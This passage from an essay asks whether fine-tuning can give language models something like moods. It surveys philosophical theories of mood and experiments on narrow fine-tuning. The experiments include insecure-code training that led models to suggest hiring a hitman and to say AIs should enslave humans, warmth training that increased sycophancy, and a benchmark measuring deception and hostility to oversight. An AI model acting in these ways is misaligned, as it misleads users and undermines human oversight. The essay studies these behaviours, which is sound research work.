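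Sizer also argues that moods are cognitively impenetrable, a term from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Roughly, a process is impenetrable if a person's beliefs cannot change it in the way that a reason changes a plan. A person may stay gloomy after learning that there is nothing to be gloomy about, whereas they would drop a plan to visit a shop after learning that it was closed. Cassaghi discusses the objection that a depressed person may feel better after deciding that the day went well. He replies that the new belief might cause the improvement automatically, without being a reason for it.

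In some ways a dispositional shift fits Sizer's description better than a human mood does, since no conversation can alter the weights behind it. But the weights also store information, so fine-tuning can add subject matter as well as a bias, as it did in the model trained on risky financial advice. Such content would count against calling the shift a mood in her sense, whereas a tendency to read messages on any subject harshly would support it. Her definition does not limit how long a bias lasts, so it does not by itself distinguish a gloomy mood from a lifelong gloomy outlook.

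### Moods as temporary tendencies to react

The psychologist Matthias Siemer proposed that a mood is, at least in essential part, a temporary disposition to make the appraisals typical of a certain emotion. An *appraisal* is an evaluation of what an event means for oneself. A person in an anxious mood tends to see threats, and may worry about a late bus, then an unread email, then a noise downstairs. The theory therefore predicts that people experience moods either as feelings about many things or as a background condition about nothing in particular.

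Siemer published two tests of this in 2005. In the first, participants recalled episodes of anger, anxiety or sadness, some about one specific object and others about many, and rated them on several scales. The second relied less on memory, which can distort such episodes. Participants kept a diary of what they were feeling at different times of day, and Siemer classified each feeling as having one object, many objects or none. He concluded that both studies supported the theory. Both relied on self-reports, so they are better evidence of how moods seem to the people in them than of the underlying disposition. A more direct test would give people in different moods the same mild provocation.

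On Siemer's account, a fine-tuned model that more often took ambiguous messages as hostile would have the right kind of disposition for a mood, if that disposition were temporary. The car-advice model is a weaker candidate because its bad advice need not involve any emotional appraisal.

Grzankowski and Textor, in *Moods*, prefer to describe moods as dispositions to have emotions. They argue that people in a bad mood notice faults and judge harshly because they are prone to anger, not the other way round. On their definition, someone is in an angry mood at a given time if they then have some property that makes it easily possible for them to feel anger at the things they encounter. The definition does not specify the property.

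Grzankowski and Textor admit that this definition covers too many cases. In their examples, Tony has a spiteful character and Harriet has an illness that makes her angry at everything. Both are easily angered, but neither is in a bad mood. Grzankowski and Textor do not offer a full solution, but they suggest that it lies in how moods come about, since people snap in and out of moods but cannot snap out of a spiteful character. They write that a hot chocolate can end a grumpy mood, but changing someone like Ebenezer Scrooge takes an experience that makes him see the world differently.

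If a model's angry replies can stand in for anger, its altered weights could be the property in their definition. A fine-tuned model that readily gives such replies would then meet the definition as easily as Tony does, and whether it was in a mood would depend on the condition they have yet to supply. If that condition is that one can snap out of a mood, a kind message would have to remove the model's tendency to reply angrily, not just produce one friendly reply. An operator can quickly detach an adapter, but does so from outside the conversation, which seems closer to curing Harriet's illness than to cheering her up.

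### The dispute over what moods are about

The main rivals to these accounts are intentionalist theories. In philosophy, a state is *intentional* if it is about something, as a fear of dogs is about dogs. Intentionalists accept that moods seem diffuse, but many say this is because moods are about something very general. Robert Solomon, for instance, placed emotions and moods on a single scale, with reactions to particular objects at one end and reactions to the world as a whole at the other.

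Grzankowski and Textor answer that an emotion can be as general as a mood. A man who furiously shouts that he hates people feels an emotion about humanity, and during a panic attack everything around a person may seem frightening. They also imagine a world containing only two dogs and one person. If the person hates both dogs and himself, he hates everything, but it doesn't follow that he is in a hateful mood.

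They instead compare a mood to superglue, which sticks to almost anything without being about the things it sticks to. Someone who has drunk a lot of champagne finds almost everything funny because almost anything can trigger his amusement. If he sat in a dark room where nothing happened, he would still be in the mood, but nothing would trigger his amusement. The comparison also helps explain why people in a bad mood look for targets. An angry man who learns that his dinner is good moves on to complain about the service. He would not need to look for a new target if his anger were already about everything.

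Cassaghi reaches a similar conclusion from the way people explain behaviour. "Benny ran from the room because she was anxious" is a complete explanation, whereas "because she believed" is not, since it leaves out what she believed. An intentionalist could reply that anxiety has a hidden content, such as that her whole environment is dangerous. But that environment includes the space outside the room, so this content would give her no reason to leave.

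More recent intentionalists avoid the claim that moods are about everything. As Grzankowski and Textor quote her, Christine Tappolet holds that an anxious mood is a perceptual experience of the likely possibility that something or other will be fearsome. They offer three counterexamples:

- A person in a nostalgic mood is absorbed in what has already happened, not in what might happen.
- A visitor who wanders into a bad part of an unfamiliar city may sense that something could threaten her at any moment. She is having a moment of panic, not a mood.
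- Someone who wakes up exhausted can be in a foul mood on a free day at home, when nothing is likely to annoy them.

Mauro Rossi proposes instead that moods are about objects the person cannot identify. Grzankowski and Textor reply that ordinary fear can also have an unidentified object, as when someone wakes with a sense of dread and only later remembers a dangerous task ahead. An irritable person, however, may know exactly what is annoying them, first the coffee and then the dry bagel.

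These arguments rely on judgements about which cases deserve the word "mood", so a committed intentionalist can resist them. Uriah Kriegel, for example, denies that an emotion ever represents its object in quite the way a mood does, though Grzankowski and Textor consider this reply ad hoc. The dispute affects what would count as evidence that a model is in a mood. If Tappolet is right, a model in an anxious mood must in some sense represent threats as likely, whereas if moods are only dispositions, it is enough that many different inputs easily produce anxious responses.

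Philosophers also disagree about whether a disposition can feel the way a mood does. Tappolet objects that dispositions don't feel like anything and that only the resulting emotions do. Grzankowski and Textor agree that moods feel a certain way but think dispositions can too. For example, when someone strains to open a jar of jam, their hand is disposed to turn if the lid gives way, and they can feel the tension that creates this disposition. Cassaghi argues instead that moods have no feeling of their own. In his view, an anxious person has many small fears, notices the bodily sensations without attending to what each fear is about, and mistakes the blend of sensations for the feeling of the mood.

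If a mood must itself be felt, a model without experience cannot have one, whatever its dispositions. Cassaghi's account only partly removes this obstacle, because he holds that a mood has to cause the matching emotions, which he treats as felt states.

### Moods that monitor circumstances

Carolyn Price defends an intentionalist theory on which moods have a function. In *Affect without Object*, Price (2006) describes Annie, who comes home irritable and snaps at her colleague Bill when he phones about a problem at work. Eric Lormand had argued that an irritable mood explains such behaviour only as a familiar regularity, not by giving Annie a reason, and that this suggests the mood isn't about anything. Price replies that states that are about something can also explain behaviour without giving a reason for it. For example, Annie might agree to Bill's pay rise because she has just seen a large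 spider coming towards her. Her perception is about the spider, but it gives her no reason to raise Bill's pay.

In Price's theory, irritability and apprehension are states of vigilance. In one example, the state that triggers Annie's irritability represents that people are more likely than usual to treat her offensively soon. It prepares her to notice an insult sooner and respond more strongly, but doesn't prompt any particular action. Someone who wakes at night in a panic about nothing in particular feels an urge to flee, whereas an apprehensive person is only ready to flee if something happens.

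Price sets two conditions for a state to have such content. The mechanism that produces the state must have the function of bringing about a response when a certain condition holds, and the state must normally carry the information that the condition holds. "Normally" here refers to the history that explains why the mechanism exists, so the state can be wrong most of the time. Irritability caused by too much coffee is therefore a genuine but mistaken mood. Since these moods concern only the near future, they can also be inappropriate because they last too long. Price says personality traits differ from them in this respect.

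Her theory covers only irritability and apprehension, and she leaves open whether all moods concern the future, so nostalgia is a less serious problem for her than it first seems. Her two conditions are hard for a fine-tuned model to meet. The shift produced by fine-tuning would have to come from a mechanism that puts the model on guard when trouble becomes more likely. A tendency that is equally strong whether or not trouble is likely, and that has no history of tracking it, would not be a mood in her sense.

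Monitoring is also central to Muk Yan Wong's theory of what causes moods, a question that Griffiths admitted was a pressing problem for his own account. Wong suggests that the mood mechanism compares a person's physical and mental energy with the demands of the environment, then biases attention, memory and style of reasoning so that the person takes on suitable tasks with a suitable amount of effort. Wong (2016) adds in *The mood-emotion loop* that moods and emotions can sustain each other. A mood biases how a person appraises events, the resulting emotions produce bodily reactions that affect the person's energy, and the change in energy affects the mood. Wong allows that there may be more to a mood than this process, such as how it feels.

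McGuire, in *Mood as More Than a Monitor of Energy*, accepts that a theory should explain what produces moods but argues that a single scale of energy cannot do so. Two people may be equally tired before the same deadline, yet one may become anxious and the other irritable. She thinks that counting mental fatigue and depleted self-control as low energy helps, but not enough. She suggests adding dimensions that psychologists already use to explain emotions, including whether events help or hinder a person's goals, how much control the person has and how well they can cope.

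Her criticism seems right, but it doesn't count against the idea of monitoring. Whether the mechanism tracks energy or several things at once, the mood has to change when the things it tracks change. The fine-tuned weights stay fixed, so on this type of account fine-tuning could at most change the monitor itself. It might, for instance, make a model treat more tasks as beyond its abilities, so that it enters a given mood more easily. McGuire's dimensions are easier to apply to a language model than Wong's energy scale, because a model doesn't tire as it works. The impossible puzzles given to Gemma, for example, blocked its progress towards a goal and left it little control over the outcome.

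### Functional conditions as a third category

Work on happiness provides the most direct argument that a disposition need not be a trait. In *Happiness and the Metaphysics of Affect*, Haybron (2022) rejects the view that happiness is just a series of pleasant experiences. In his view, someone with depression who is in a good mood for a moment but liable to slide back is still depressed. He attributes this to their *mood propensity*, the disposition to experience certain moods and emotions.

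Some critics reply that happiness consists of what is actually happening in a person's mind, so a mere disposition cannot be part of it. Haybron thinks the difficulty comes from sorting all emotional phenomena into passing states and lasting traits. He proposes a further category, the *functional condition*, which consists of the variable dispositions that affect how a system functions, or of the processes and settings that underlie them. A car whose engine knocks once because of bad fuel may be in excellent condition, but one whose engine tends to knock is in worse condition. We can assess a system's condition by asking whether it works properly, as a car buyer would, or by asking how it is currently set up to function, such as whether a car is in four-wheel drive.

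To show how this applies to emotion, Haybron imagines a robot that guards a warehouse and has only one emotion-like dimension, its level of anxiety. When it finds a cockroach, it removes it and carries on as before. When it detects a burglar, it goes on high alert, sounding the alarm, locking the doors and treating small anomalies as threats, and it relaxes only gradually after the police have gone. Staying on high alert all the time would drain the battery and cause false alarms, so after several break-ins in a few weeks, the robot instead raises its sensitivity so that weaker evidence puts it on high alert. If things stay quiet for long enough, it lowers the sensitivity again.

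Dealing with the cockroach corresponds to a minor pleasure or annoyance. High alert corresponds to a mood or emotion, which Haybron calls an operating mode. The raised sensitivity corresponds to a mood propensity, which he calls a readiness condition. A readiness condition is purely dispositional, whereas an operating mode also involves activity, such as the scanning a robot does on high alert. A robot can be relaxed while its sensitivity is set high, but its calm is then fragile, like that of a person with generalised anxiety disorder who has just had a massage.

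Haybron also pictures anxiety as a ball on a line with hills and valleys. The ball's position is the current level of anxiety, and the valleys are the levels towards which it tends to roll. Just after the massage, the ball is in the low-anxiety region, but a deep valley of high anxiety lies close by with hardly a hill in between, so someone who recorded only the ball's position would miss the tendency towards high anxiety.

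The raised sensitivity affects how the robot responds to every noise in the building, and it may last for weeks. It still isn't a trait, because the robot raised it in response to break-ins and will lower it when they stop. Haybron writes of "traits" and "personality", not of temperament, but his distinction applies to temperament too. A person with an easygoing nature can have a bad month. Haybron thinks it would make no sense for people to be equally prone to anxiety in all circumstances, since anxiety should come more easily in a war zone than after months on a beach. The robot's counterpart to a temperament would be whatever stays the same throughout, such as how many break-ins it takes to raise the sensitivity, how far it rises and how quickly it falls.

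This complicates the equation used for Ana and Ben, which treated reactivity, $\kappa$, as a fixed part of temperament. Suppose instead that a robot's reactivity depends on the number of break-ins in the past month, $n$:

$$\kappa = \kappa_0 + c\,n$$

The numbers here are again invented. Robot A has $\kappa_0 = 1$ and $c = 0.25$ and has had four break-ins, so its reactivity is 2. Robot B has $\kappa_0 = 2$ and $c = 0$, so its reactivity is always 2. If a researcher tests both with the same burglar this month, the robots respond equally strongly. After a month without break-ins, A's reactivity is 1 and B's is still 2. The researcher measured A's reactivity correctly the first time but would have been wrong to treat it as permanent. A's temperament consists of the values of $\kappa_0$ and $c$, and the researcher has to test A under at least two sets of circumstances to find them.

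Haybron thinks psychologists sometimes mistake people's current condition for their personality. A widely used personality questionnaire asks respondents to describe themselves as they generally are now, with items about being the life of the party or getting stressed easily. A woman whose house burned down a few weeks ago might give answers quite unlike her usual ones, and they would reflect her current condition more than her personality.

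Haybron also cites a study of how employed and unemployed people spend their time. The two groups had similarly pleasant experiences overall, but the unemployed enjoyed any given activity less. Haybron interprets this to mean that the unemployed were in a worse emotional condition and made up for it by spending more time on activities they liked. If so, the difference in emotional condition could be seen only by comparing the same activity across groups, not from the overall average.

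Separating conditions from states is harder in practice. When Haybron and David Yaden tested questions about dispositions for a well-being scale, only one, about being able to laugh about lots of things, was predictive enough to keep. People who are disposed to feel sad usually feel sad often, so questions about dispositions and questions about states tend to get similar answers in large surveys.

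Haybron defines a functional condition broadly enough to include a dispositional shift. He explicitly mentions parameter settings, and a model's weights are its parameters. The system doesn't have to change its own settings, since four-wheel drive counts even though the driver selects it. An operator can similarly choose whether to run a model with its adapter.

Haybron describes an emotional condition as a summary evaluation of how things are going for the individual. A warehouse security robot might become more sensitive after break-ins, so that staff can learn how safe the building is by checking its alert level. If an engineer turns up the sensitivity by hand on a quiet night, the robot behaves as it would after weeks of break-ins, but its sensitivity no longer reflects what has happened in the warehouse. Similarly, a dispositional shift in a language model would be an emotional condition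 only if it responded to how things were going for the model, and a shift that stays the same through praise, insult and failure does not. If the shift came from an adapter, and the developer merged that adapter into the weights and deleted the original model, no one could switch the tendency off. The model would behave exactly as before, but the tendency would be harder to call a setting and easier to call part of how the model is built.

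## Experiments on behaviour after narrow fine-tuning

A change in behaviour is worth comparing with a mood or a temperament only if it is broad. If the car-advice model gave bad advice only about cars, it would just have learned a bad habit. Researchers have also tested for broad changes after training models on other material, including insecure code, friendly replies and swearing.

### Insecure code and its controls

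Betley and colleagues first released their insecure-code results in February 2025 and published an extended version in *Nature* in January 2026. Their dataset contained 6,000 programming requests, each followed by code with a security flaw and no explanation. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets everyone on the computer alter the copy. After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests of the same kind.

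The researchers then asked the model eight questions unrelated to programming, about boredom, quick money, a dinner party, gender roles, an unwanted husband, a single wish, ruling the world and the model's philosophical thoughts. A separate GPT-4o graded each answer for harm from 0 to 100, and a similar check removed incoherent answers. About 20% of the answers were harmful, and these included a suggestion to hire a hitman and a claim that AIs should enslave humans. The same training had a stronger effect on the newer GPT-4.1, which gave harmful answers about half the time, and a weaker effect on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini.

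Models fine-tuned in nearly the same way on secure code did not become broadly harmful, so fine-tuning on code is not enough by itself to cause the change. In the educational control, a model learned from the same insecure code, but the user explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching, and that model did not become broadly harmful either. Betley and colleagues suspect that the important factor is the intent the examples imply, since it is wrong to hide a flaw in a customer's code but not to write the same flaw for a lecture.

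The researchers also trained some models to comply with harmful requests. These models complied, but did not show the same tendency to answer innocent questions harmfully. The insecure-code models did show that tendency, yet they usually still refused openly harmful requests. This makes it hard to describe the change as a loss of effortful control in Rothbart's sense, because a model that had simply lost its restraint should have stopped refusing.

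The shift also depends on format. When Betley and colleagues required answers in the form of Python code or JSON, a format for structured data, the rate of harmful answers went up. With the Python format, it went up even in models that had seemed unaffected before. Format also mattered when they fine-tuned a model on 14,927 number sequences, which GPT-4o had produced under an instruction to be evil. The training data left out the instruction, but many of the sequences contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The resulting model gave harmful answers most often when the question had the same layout as the training examples. This does not rule out a temperament, since a person's temper can also be worse at work than at home. But a test in one format can miss a tendency that another format would reveal.

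Betley and colleagues also trained a base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. It replied to everything with code, so they put each question inside a programming task. The model often gave harmful answers after training on insecure code, and did so much less often after training on secure code. The exact rates are uncertain because some answers, such as a line of code that displays an invitation to join a cult, are both insecure code and harmful talk. Even so, the shift does not seem to depend on the model already having an assistant character.

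### Training a friendlier tone

Warmth is closer than harmful advice to what people ordinarily mean by mood, because harmful advice concerns what a model recommends more than how it sounds. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT. They instructed it to make each reply sound friendlier and more empathetic while preserving its meaning and factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer.

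They then tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models were more likely than the originals to answer wrongly, by 7.43 percentage points on average and by 11 points when the user's message included a false belief. They were also about 40% more likely to affirm such beliefs, which is a form of *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In one example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model sympathises and agrees.

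The size of the effect depended on what else the user wrote. The gap in errors between warm and original models grew from 7.43 to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and shrank to 5.24 when the user expressed admiration or deference. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference. If training had changed only the baseline, the gap would have stayed the same whatever the user expressed. Training seems to have changed how strongly the warm models respond to at least one emotional cue, although a wrong answer about medicine is not itself an emotional response.

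Ibrahim and colleagues ran four follow-up experiments to rule out other explanations:

- **General ability and safeguards.** The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates.
- **Length.** Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter replies contained more errors. After the researchers adjusted for length, warmth still added 6.99 points to the error rate.
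- **Cold training.** They trained three of the models on the same conversations with replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Errors ranged from 3 points higher than the original model's to 13 points lower.
- **Instructions.** They gave three untrained models a written instruction to be warm. Accuracy often fell here too, but by less and less consistently.

The last result matters for the comparison with mood because a temporary instruction can also make a model friendlier and less accurate. Friendliness and error are probably already linked in the original models, and fine-tuning makes the friendly, less accurate way of answering the default.

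Current models show a similar link in the other direction. *FIGS* (2026) reports tests of eight of them in longer conversations, without any fine-tuning. They failed a sycophancy test between 26.2% and 64.4% of the time, but seven of the eight failed to give users deserved validation in at most 5.5% of cases. Instructing the models to be accurate made this second failure more common in all eight. The rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 0.9% to 15.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Sycophancy also increased as the conversation went on. Because 94% of the sycophancy failures came after the first reply, a test with only one question per conversation would miss most of them.

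### Whether warmth itself is to blame

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the Oxford experiment lacked an important control: training on the same conversations with no change of tone. They rebuilt the dataset with more conversations (15,870) and trained three models on the original replies, warm versions, and versions whose tone suited the topic.

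Training on the original replies did at least as much damage overall as training on the warm ones. With the original replies, Llama-3.1-8B lost 14 points on a test of school mathematics and 16 on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. With the warm versions, it gained 2 points in mathematics and lost 8 on MASK. Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to a mismatch between long, chatty training conversations and short factual test questions.

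This does not fully explain the earlier result, because the cold models in the Oxford experiment learned from the same conversations as the warm ones and mostly kept their accuracy. But the two controls are not equivalent. Training on terse, direct replies may improve scores on factual tests, which would make warm training look worse by comparison. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations, so their models had more opportunity to change.

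The next dataset was smaller, with 4,803 examples, and resembled the test questions more closely. Most of the losses shrank. Llama's mathematics score, for example, fell by only 1 point after warm training. But the MASK scores of all three models still fell, by 23, 9 and 13 points. When the tone suited the topic, two of the models lost 8 and 6 points and the third gained 20. The test has only 125 items and its results can vary widely; one model gained 32 points after training on the unaltered conversations. Still, the losses suggest that a uniformly warm tone makes models less honest under pressure, even when the training material suits the test.

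Warm training on this dataset did not increase sycophancy on a separate test. But all three models already gave the sycophantic answer more than 93% of the time, so they had little room to get worse.

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested whether warm models are also easier to talk into giving harmful help. They fine-tuned four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on generic warm replies, and two became easier to manipulate. One warm model offered sympathetic support to a user who wanted to torture someone, then described methods.

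Cheung and Yang then rewrote the training conversations so that the user was blunt and sceptical, while the assistant stayed warm and calmed things down. Models trained on these conversations were warmer than the original models and safer on both tests. When the researchers rewrote only the user's side, most of the safety benefit remained, but the added warmth disappeared. One of the tests counted any reply without recognisable refusal wording as harmful, so its rates are approximate.

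How readily a warm model agrees with people depends partly on the examples it learned warmth from. If the assistant in those examples is kind only to people it agrees with, the model may learn kindness and agreement together. It can learn to be kind without agreeing if the examples include kind refusals. A good mood may also make a person both friendlier and more compliant, but nobody can choose in advance which of those effects the mood will have.

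### A model that swears

In an informal experiment, a researcher changed a model's tone by training it on text with added swearing. Llama-3.1-8B wrote short accounts of topics from Wikipedia, and another model added the swearing without changing the facts. That model and one other then checked the results, and the researcher discarded any that either judged hostile to the reader or otherwise objectionable. A copy of Llama trained on the roughly 2,000 remaining accounts swore when answering the questions from the insecure-code experiment, and an automatic grader scored many of its answers as badly misaligned.

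The researcher then read the 75 answers with the worst scores and judged only 10 clearly malicious and 2 selfish but not malicious. Many of the others were merely rude or odd. Asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the swearing model proposed a global minimum wage and a ban on most fossil fuels. Offered one wish, it once asked for a body so that it could experience what it had read about. Its answers were also less coherent than before fine-tuning. A model trained on the accounts without swearing gave no malicious answers.

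All of these answers seemed to the researcher to suit the sort of person who swears a lot. This is weak evidence about what the training did, because it is one person's reading of a small model's output. The experiment is better evidence that an automatic score can record a change of manner as a change of values, since the grader marked answers down for swearing even after the researcher told it to ignore tone.

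### Predicting transfer from one subject to another

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, asked how closely a model's behaviour in other subjects follows its behaviour in the subject it was trained on. They trained five open models to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or sycophantic answers to legal or medical questions. They varied the amount of data, the learning rate and other settings across many training runs. A grading model counted how often each trained model gave such answers in its training subject and in others, such as cooking or home repairs.

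The two rates followed a simple rule:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

Here $p_{\text{trained}}$ is the rate in the training subject and $p_{\text{other}}$ is the rate in another subject. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. This stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, where rates are close to their limits. The slope $\beta$ is how quickly the behaviour rises in the other subject as the model learns it in the training subject.

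Suppose $\alpha = -0.8$ and $\beta = 0.6$. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would then give unsafe advice about home repairs 21% of the time, because $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Phi(-0.8) \approx 0.21$. If the medical rate rose to 84%, the home-repair rate would rise to 42%. With $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, the two rates would always be equal.

Sycophancy spread almost completely across topics. A model trained to flatter people who ask legal questions was about as likely to flatter people who ask about money or sport. Unsafe advice spread less completely. The slope from extreme sports to medicine was between 0.39 and 0.66 for four of the models, and only 0.16 for the fifth, OLMo-3.

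Within each pair of subjects, a single line fitted all five models well, accounting for at least 90% of the variation in 14 pairs. A harder test is to fit the line to four models and predict the fifth. These predictions typically accounted for 94% of the variation for sycophancy, but only 67% for unsafe advice. A developer could therefore use other models to estimate fairly well how far sycophancy will spread to a new subject, but would need to be more careful with unsafe advice.

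Most training settings moved a model along the line without changing the line's slope. Weaker training reduced unsafe advice in other subjects mainly because it also reduced it in the training subject. Changing only the last three layers, however, lowered the slope for unsafe advice. From medicine to home repairs, the slope was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when the researchers changed only the first three layers. The slope for sycophancy showed no such difference.

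A dispositional shift is a matter of degree, and some shifts depend more on the topic than others. Irritability can affect a conversation about money as easily as one about the weather, and trained sycophancy also depends little on the topic. In this respect, sycophancy is more like a mood or temperament than unsafe advice is. But Mukherjee and colleagues looked for the same behaviour across different topics, so their results do not show whether a model that learns to flatter also becomes more abusive or less truthful.

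### Eight behaviours measured separately

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark called EMERGE in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets, including insecure code, bad advice in several subjects and deliberately evil replies. They then tested the 104 trained models for eight kinds of bad behaviour on 3,202 items, leaving out any that overlapped with a model's training subject. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same questions with good answers.

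They measured each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

If a model discriminates in 20% of its answers before training and 60% afterwards, $\Delta$ is 0.4 divided by 0.8, or 0.5. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now shows the behaviour every time. The table gives averages across models and datasets. The last column gives the correlation between the change in each behaviour and the average change across behaviours.

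| Behaviour | Harmful training | Control training | Correlation with average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 | 0.65 |
| Hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) | 0.254 | 0.029 | 0.92 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 | 0.90 |
| Hostility to human oversight | 0.232 | 0.002 | 0.89 |
| Abusive content | 0.213 | −0.001 | 0.91 |
| Dangerous content | 0.175 | −0.016 | 0.80 |
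| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 0.000 | 0.74 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 0.042 | −0.021 | 0.59 |

All eight behaviours became more common on average, while the control models either hardly changed or improved. The content of the answers therefore caused most of the shift, as in the original insecure-code experiment. Deception increased most, although the models had denied facts under pressure in 40% to 70% of cases before fine-tuning.

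The eight behaviours also tended to rise or fall together. Domingues and colleagues found that this shared pattern accounted for 77.5% of the variation. Most of the rest came from deception and help with weapons, which moved more independently. The shared pattern doesn't establish that there is one underlying change, because the researchers first removed the average differences between datasets, leaving variation mainly between models. Ministral-3-14B changed a great deal on almost every behaviour and Qwen3.8-27B changed on none, which would produce a strong shared pattern even if each behaviour had its own cause. Measurements inside the models, which come next, are a better way to look for a common cause.

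Models that share this pattern can be equally "misaligned" and still behave quite differently. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of trained models with identical scores on the original eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Wang and colleagues had noticed earlier that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice tend to recommend harmful things directly.

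The effect on sycophancy was similarly uneven. After harmful training, models agreed more readily with users' political views (0.248), but they were not clearly more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user asked whether they were sure (0.005, with wide uncertainty).

The original insecure-code dataset had a weak effect on these open models. The average score across all eight was 0.00 on the questions from the first experiment, though discrimination rose by 0.18. Part of that rise may come from training on code in general, since Ministral-3-14B also changed noticeably after training on secure code. The high rates in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 therefore don't reliably predict what the same data will do to another model. Susceptibility in EMERGE had no clear relation to model size, whereas earlier experiments had often found larger effects in larger models.

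### Whether the newest models learned the trained behaviour

The two newest models in EMERGE changed very little. The average change across behaviours was 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. These two models may resist the spread of a trained behaviour, or they may not have learned the behaviour at all, so the success of the training needs to be checked first.

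Two of the datasets allow this check, because they train hallucination and sycophancy, which EMERGE also measures. The six older models all learned both behaviours to some extent, scoring from 0.479 to 0.995 for hallucination and from 0.224 to 0.832 for sycophancy. Gemma-4-31B scored only 0.010 and 0.053, and Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.000 and −0.001. Neither of these newer models convincingly showed the behaviours it had been trained on, so their low averages are not good evidence that the effects of narrow training don't spread to other behaviours in newer models.

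The check is rough because it used only 23 questions for hallucination and 71 for sycophancy, all on subjects absent from the training data. A model that had learned to flatter people only about politics would score zero, as would a model that had not learned to flatter at all. Testing the models on new questions about the training subjects would distinguish the two cases.

Domingues and colleagues suggest a technical explanation for Qwen3.8-27B's result. The model has an unusual architecture, and their low-rank adapters did not modify the part that combines information across tokens in 48 of its 64 layers, so the training may have had little effect. Training clearly affected Gemma-4-31B, but very unevenly. It changed in one respect, with a deception score of 0.425, although it had already been deceptive in about 70% of cases.

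### Tone, values and competence

A fine-tuned model can do worse because its tone, its values or its competence has changed. In EMERGE, lost competence explains only a small part of the change in behaviour. Harmful training lowered scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following by 1.36 points on average, while the control models gained 0.14. Larger losses of ability came with only slightly larger increases in bad behaviour. Ministral-3-14B is a partial exception, with both the largest shift in behaviour and a loss of 6.67 points.

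Incoherent replies are a more serious concern. Every model produced more of them after harmful training, and Qwen3-8B's share of coherent replies fell by 26.5 percentage points. The benchmark excludes incoherent replies from its rates of bad behaviour, so those rates describe only part of what the trained models wrote. Confusion can also look like malice to a grader, as it did in some of the swearing model's answers.

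Most of the remaining change in the harmful models is in what they recommend, assert or are willing to do, which in Cloninger's terms is closer to character than to temperament. None of the eight behaviours in EMERGE is a measure of affect. The closest is abusive content, which mixes hostility with a willingness to write insults on request. A model can suggest robbing a bank in a cheerful tone. The harmful models may also have become angrier or gloomier, but these tests were not designed to detect that.

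Emotional tone changed most clearly in experiments that trained it directly, such as those that produced the warm models and the calmer version of Gemma. These changes were also broad, and sometimes affected more than tone. Training for warmth made models more willing to agree with false beliefs, though Cheung and Yang's results indicate that training on other examples of warmth can have different side effects.

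These experiments mostly measure a level. The researchers ask a question in a new conversation, record the answer and start again, which is like taking a single reading from Ben before anything has happened to him. The sad messages in the Oxford experiment are an exception, since they show a trained model responding differently to an emotional event. But the researchers recorded only the immediate answer, so the results don't show how long the effect would last as the conversation continued.

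## Measurements inside the model before and after training

In the behavioural tests, harmful fine-tuning made several kinds of bad behaviour more common at once, but the tests could not show whether one internal change caused them all. To look for such a change, researchers record a model's activations before and after training. If they do this with both calm and upsetting prompts, they can also check whether training changed the model's baseline or its reactivity.

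### Extracting a persona vector

The activations in one layer of a model are thousands of numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A persona vector is a direction in that space that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy.

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues automated the search for these directions. As Anthropic describes the method, it needs only the name of a trait and a description:

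1. Software writes prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite.
2. The model replies under both kinds of prompt.
3. The software averages the model's activations over the replies that show the trait, and separately over the replies that don't.
4. It subtracts the second average from the first.

The result is

$$v = \bar a_{\text{trait}} - \bar a_{\text{no trait}}$$

Both sets of replies are fluent answers to questions, so the subtraction cancels most of what they share and leaves mainly the trait.

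To find how far fine-tuning has moved a model along $v$, a researcher can give the original and the fine-tuned model the same prompts and calculate

$$s = \frac{(\bar a_{\text{after}} - \bar a_{\text{before}})\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products, and $\lVert v\rVert$ is the length of $v$. Suppose a model has only two activations, which average (5, 6) when it is sycophantic and (2, 2) when it is not. Then $v$ is (3, 4), with length 5. If fine-tuning changes the model's average activations by (3, 4), $s$ is 25/5 = 5. If it changes them by (4, −3), the change is just as large, but $s$ is 0 because none of the change is in the direction of sycophancy.

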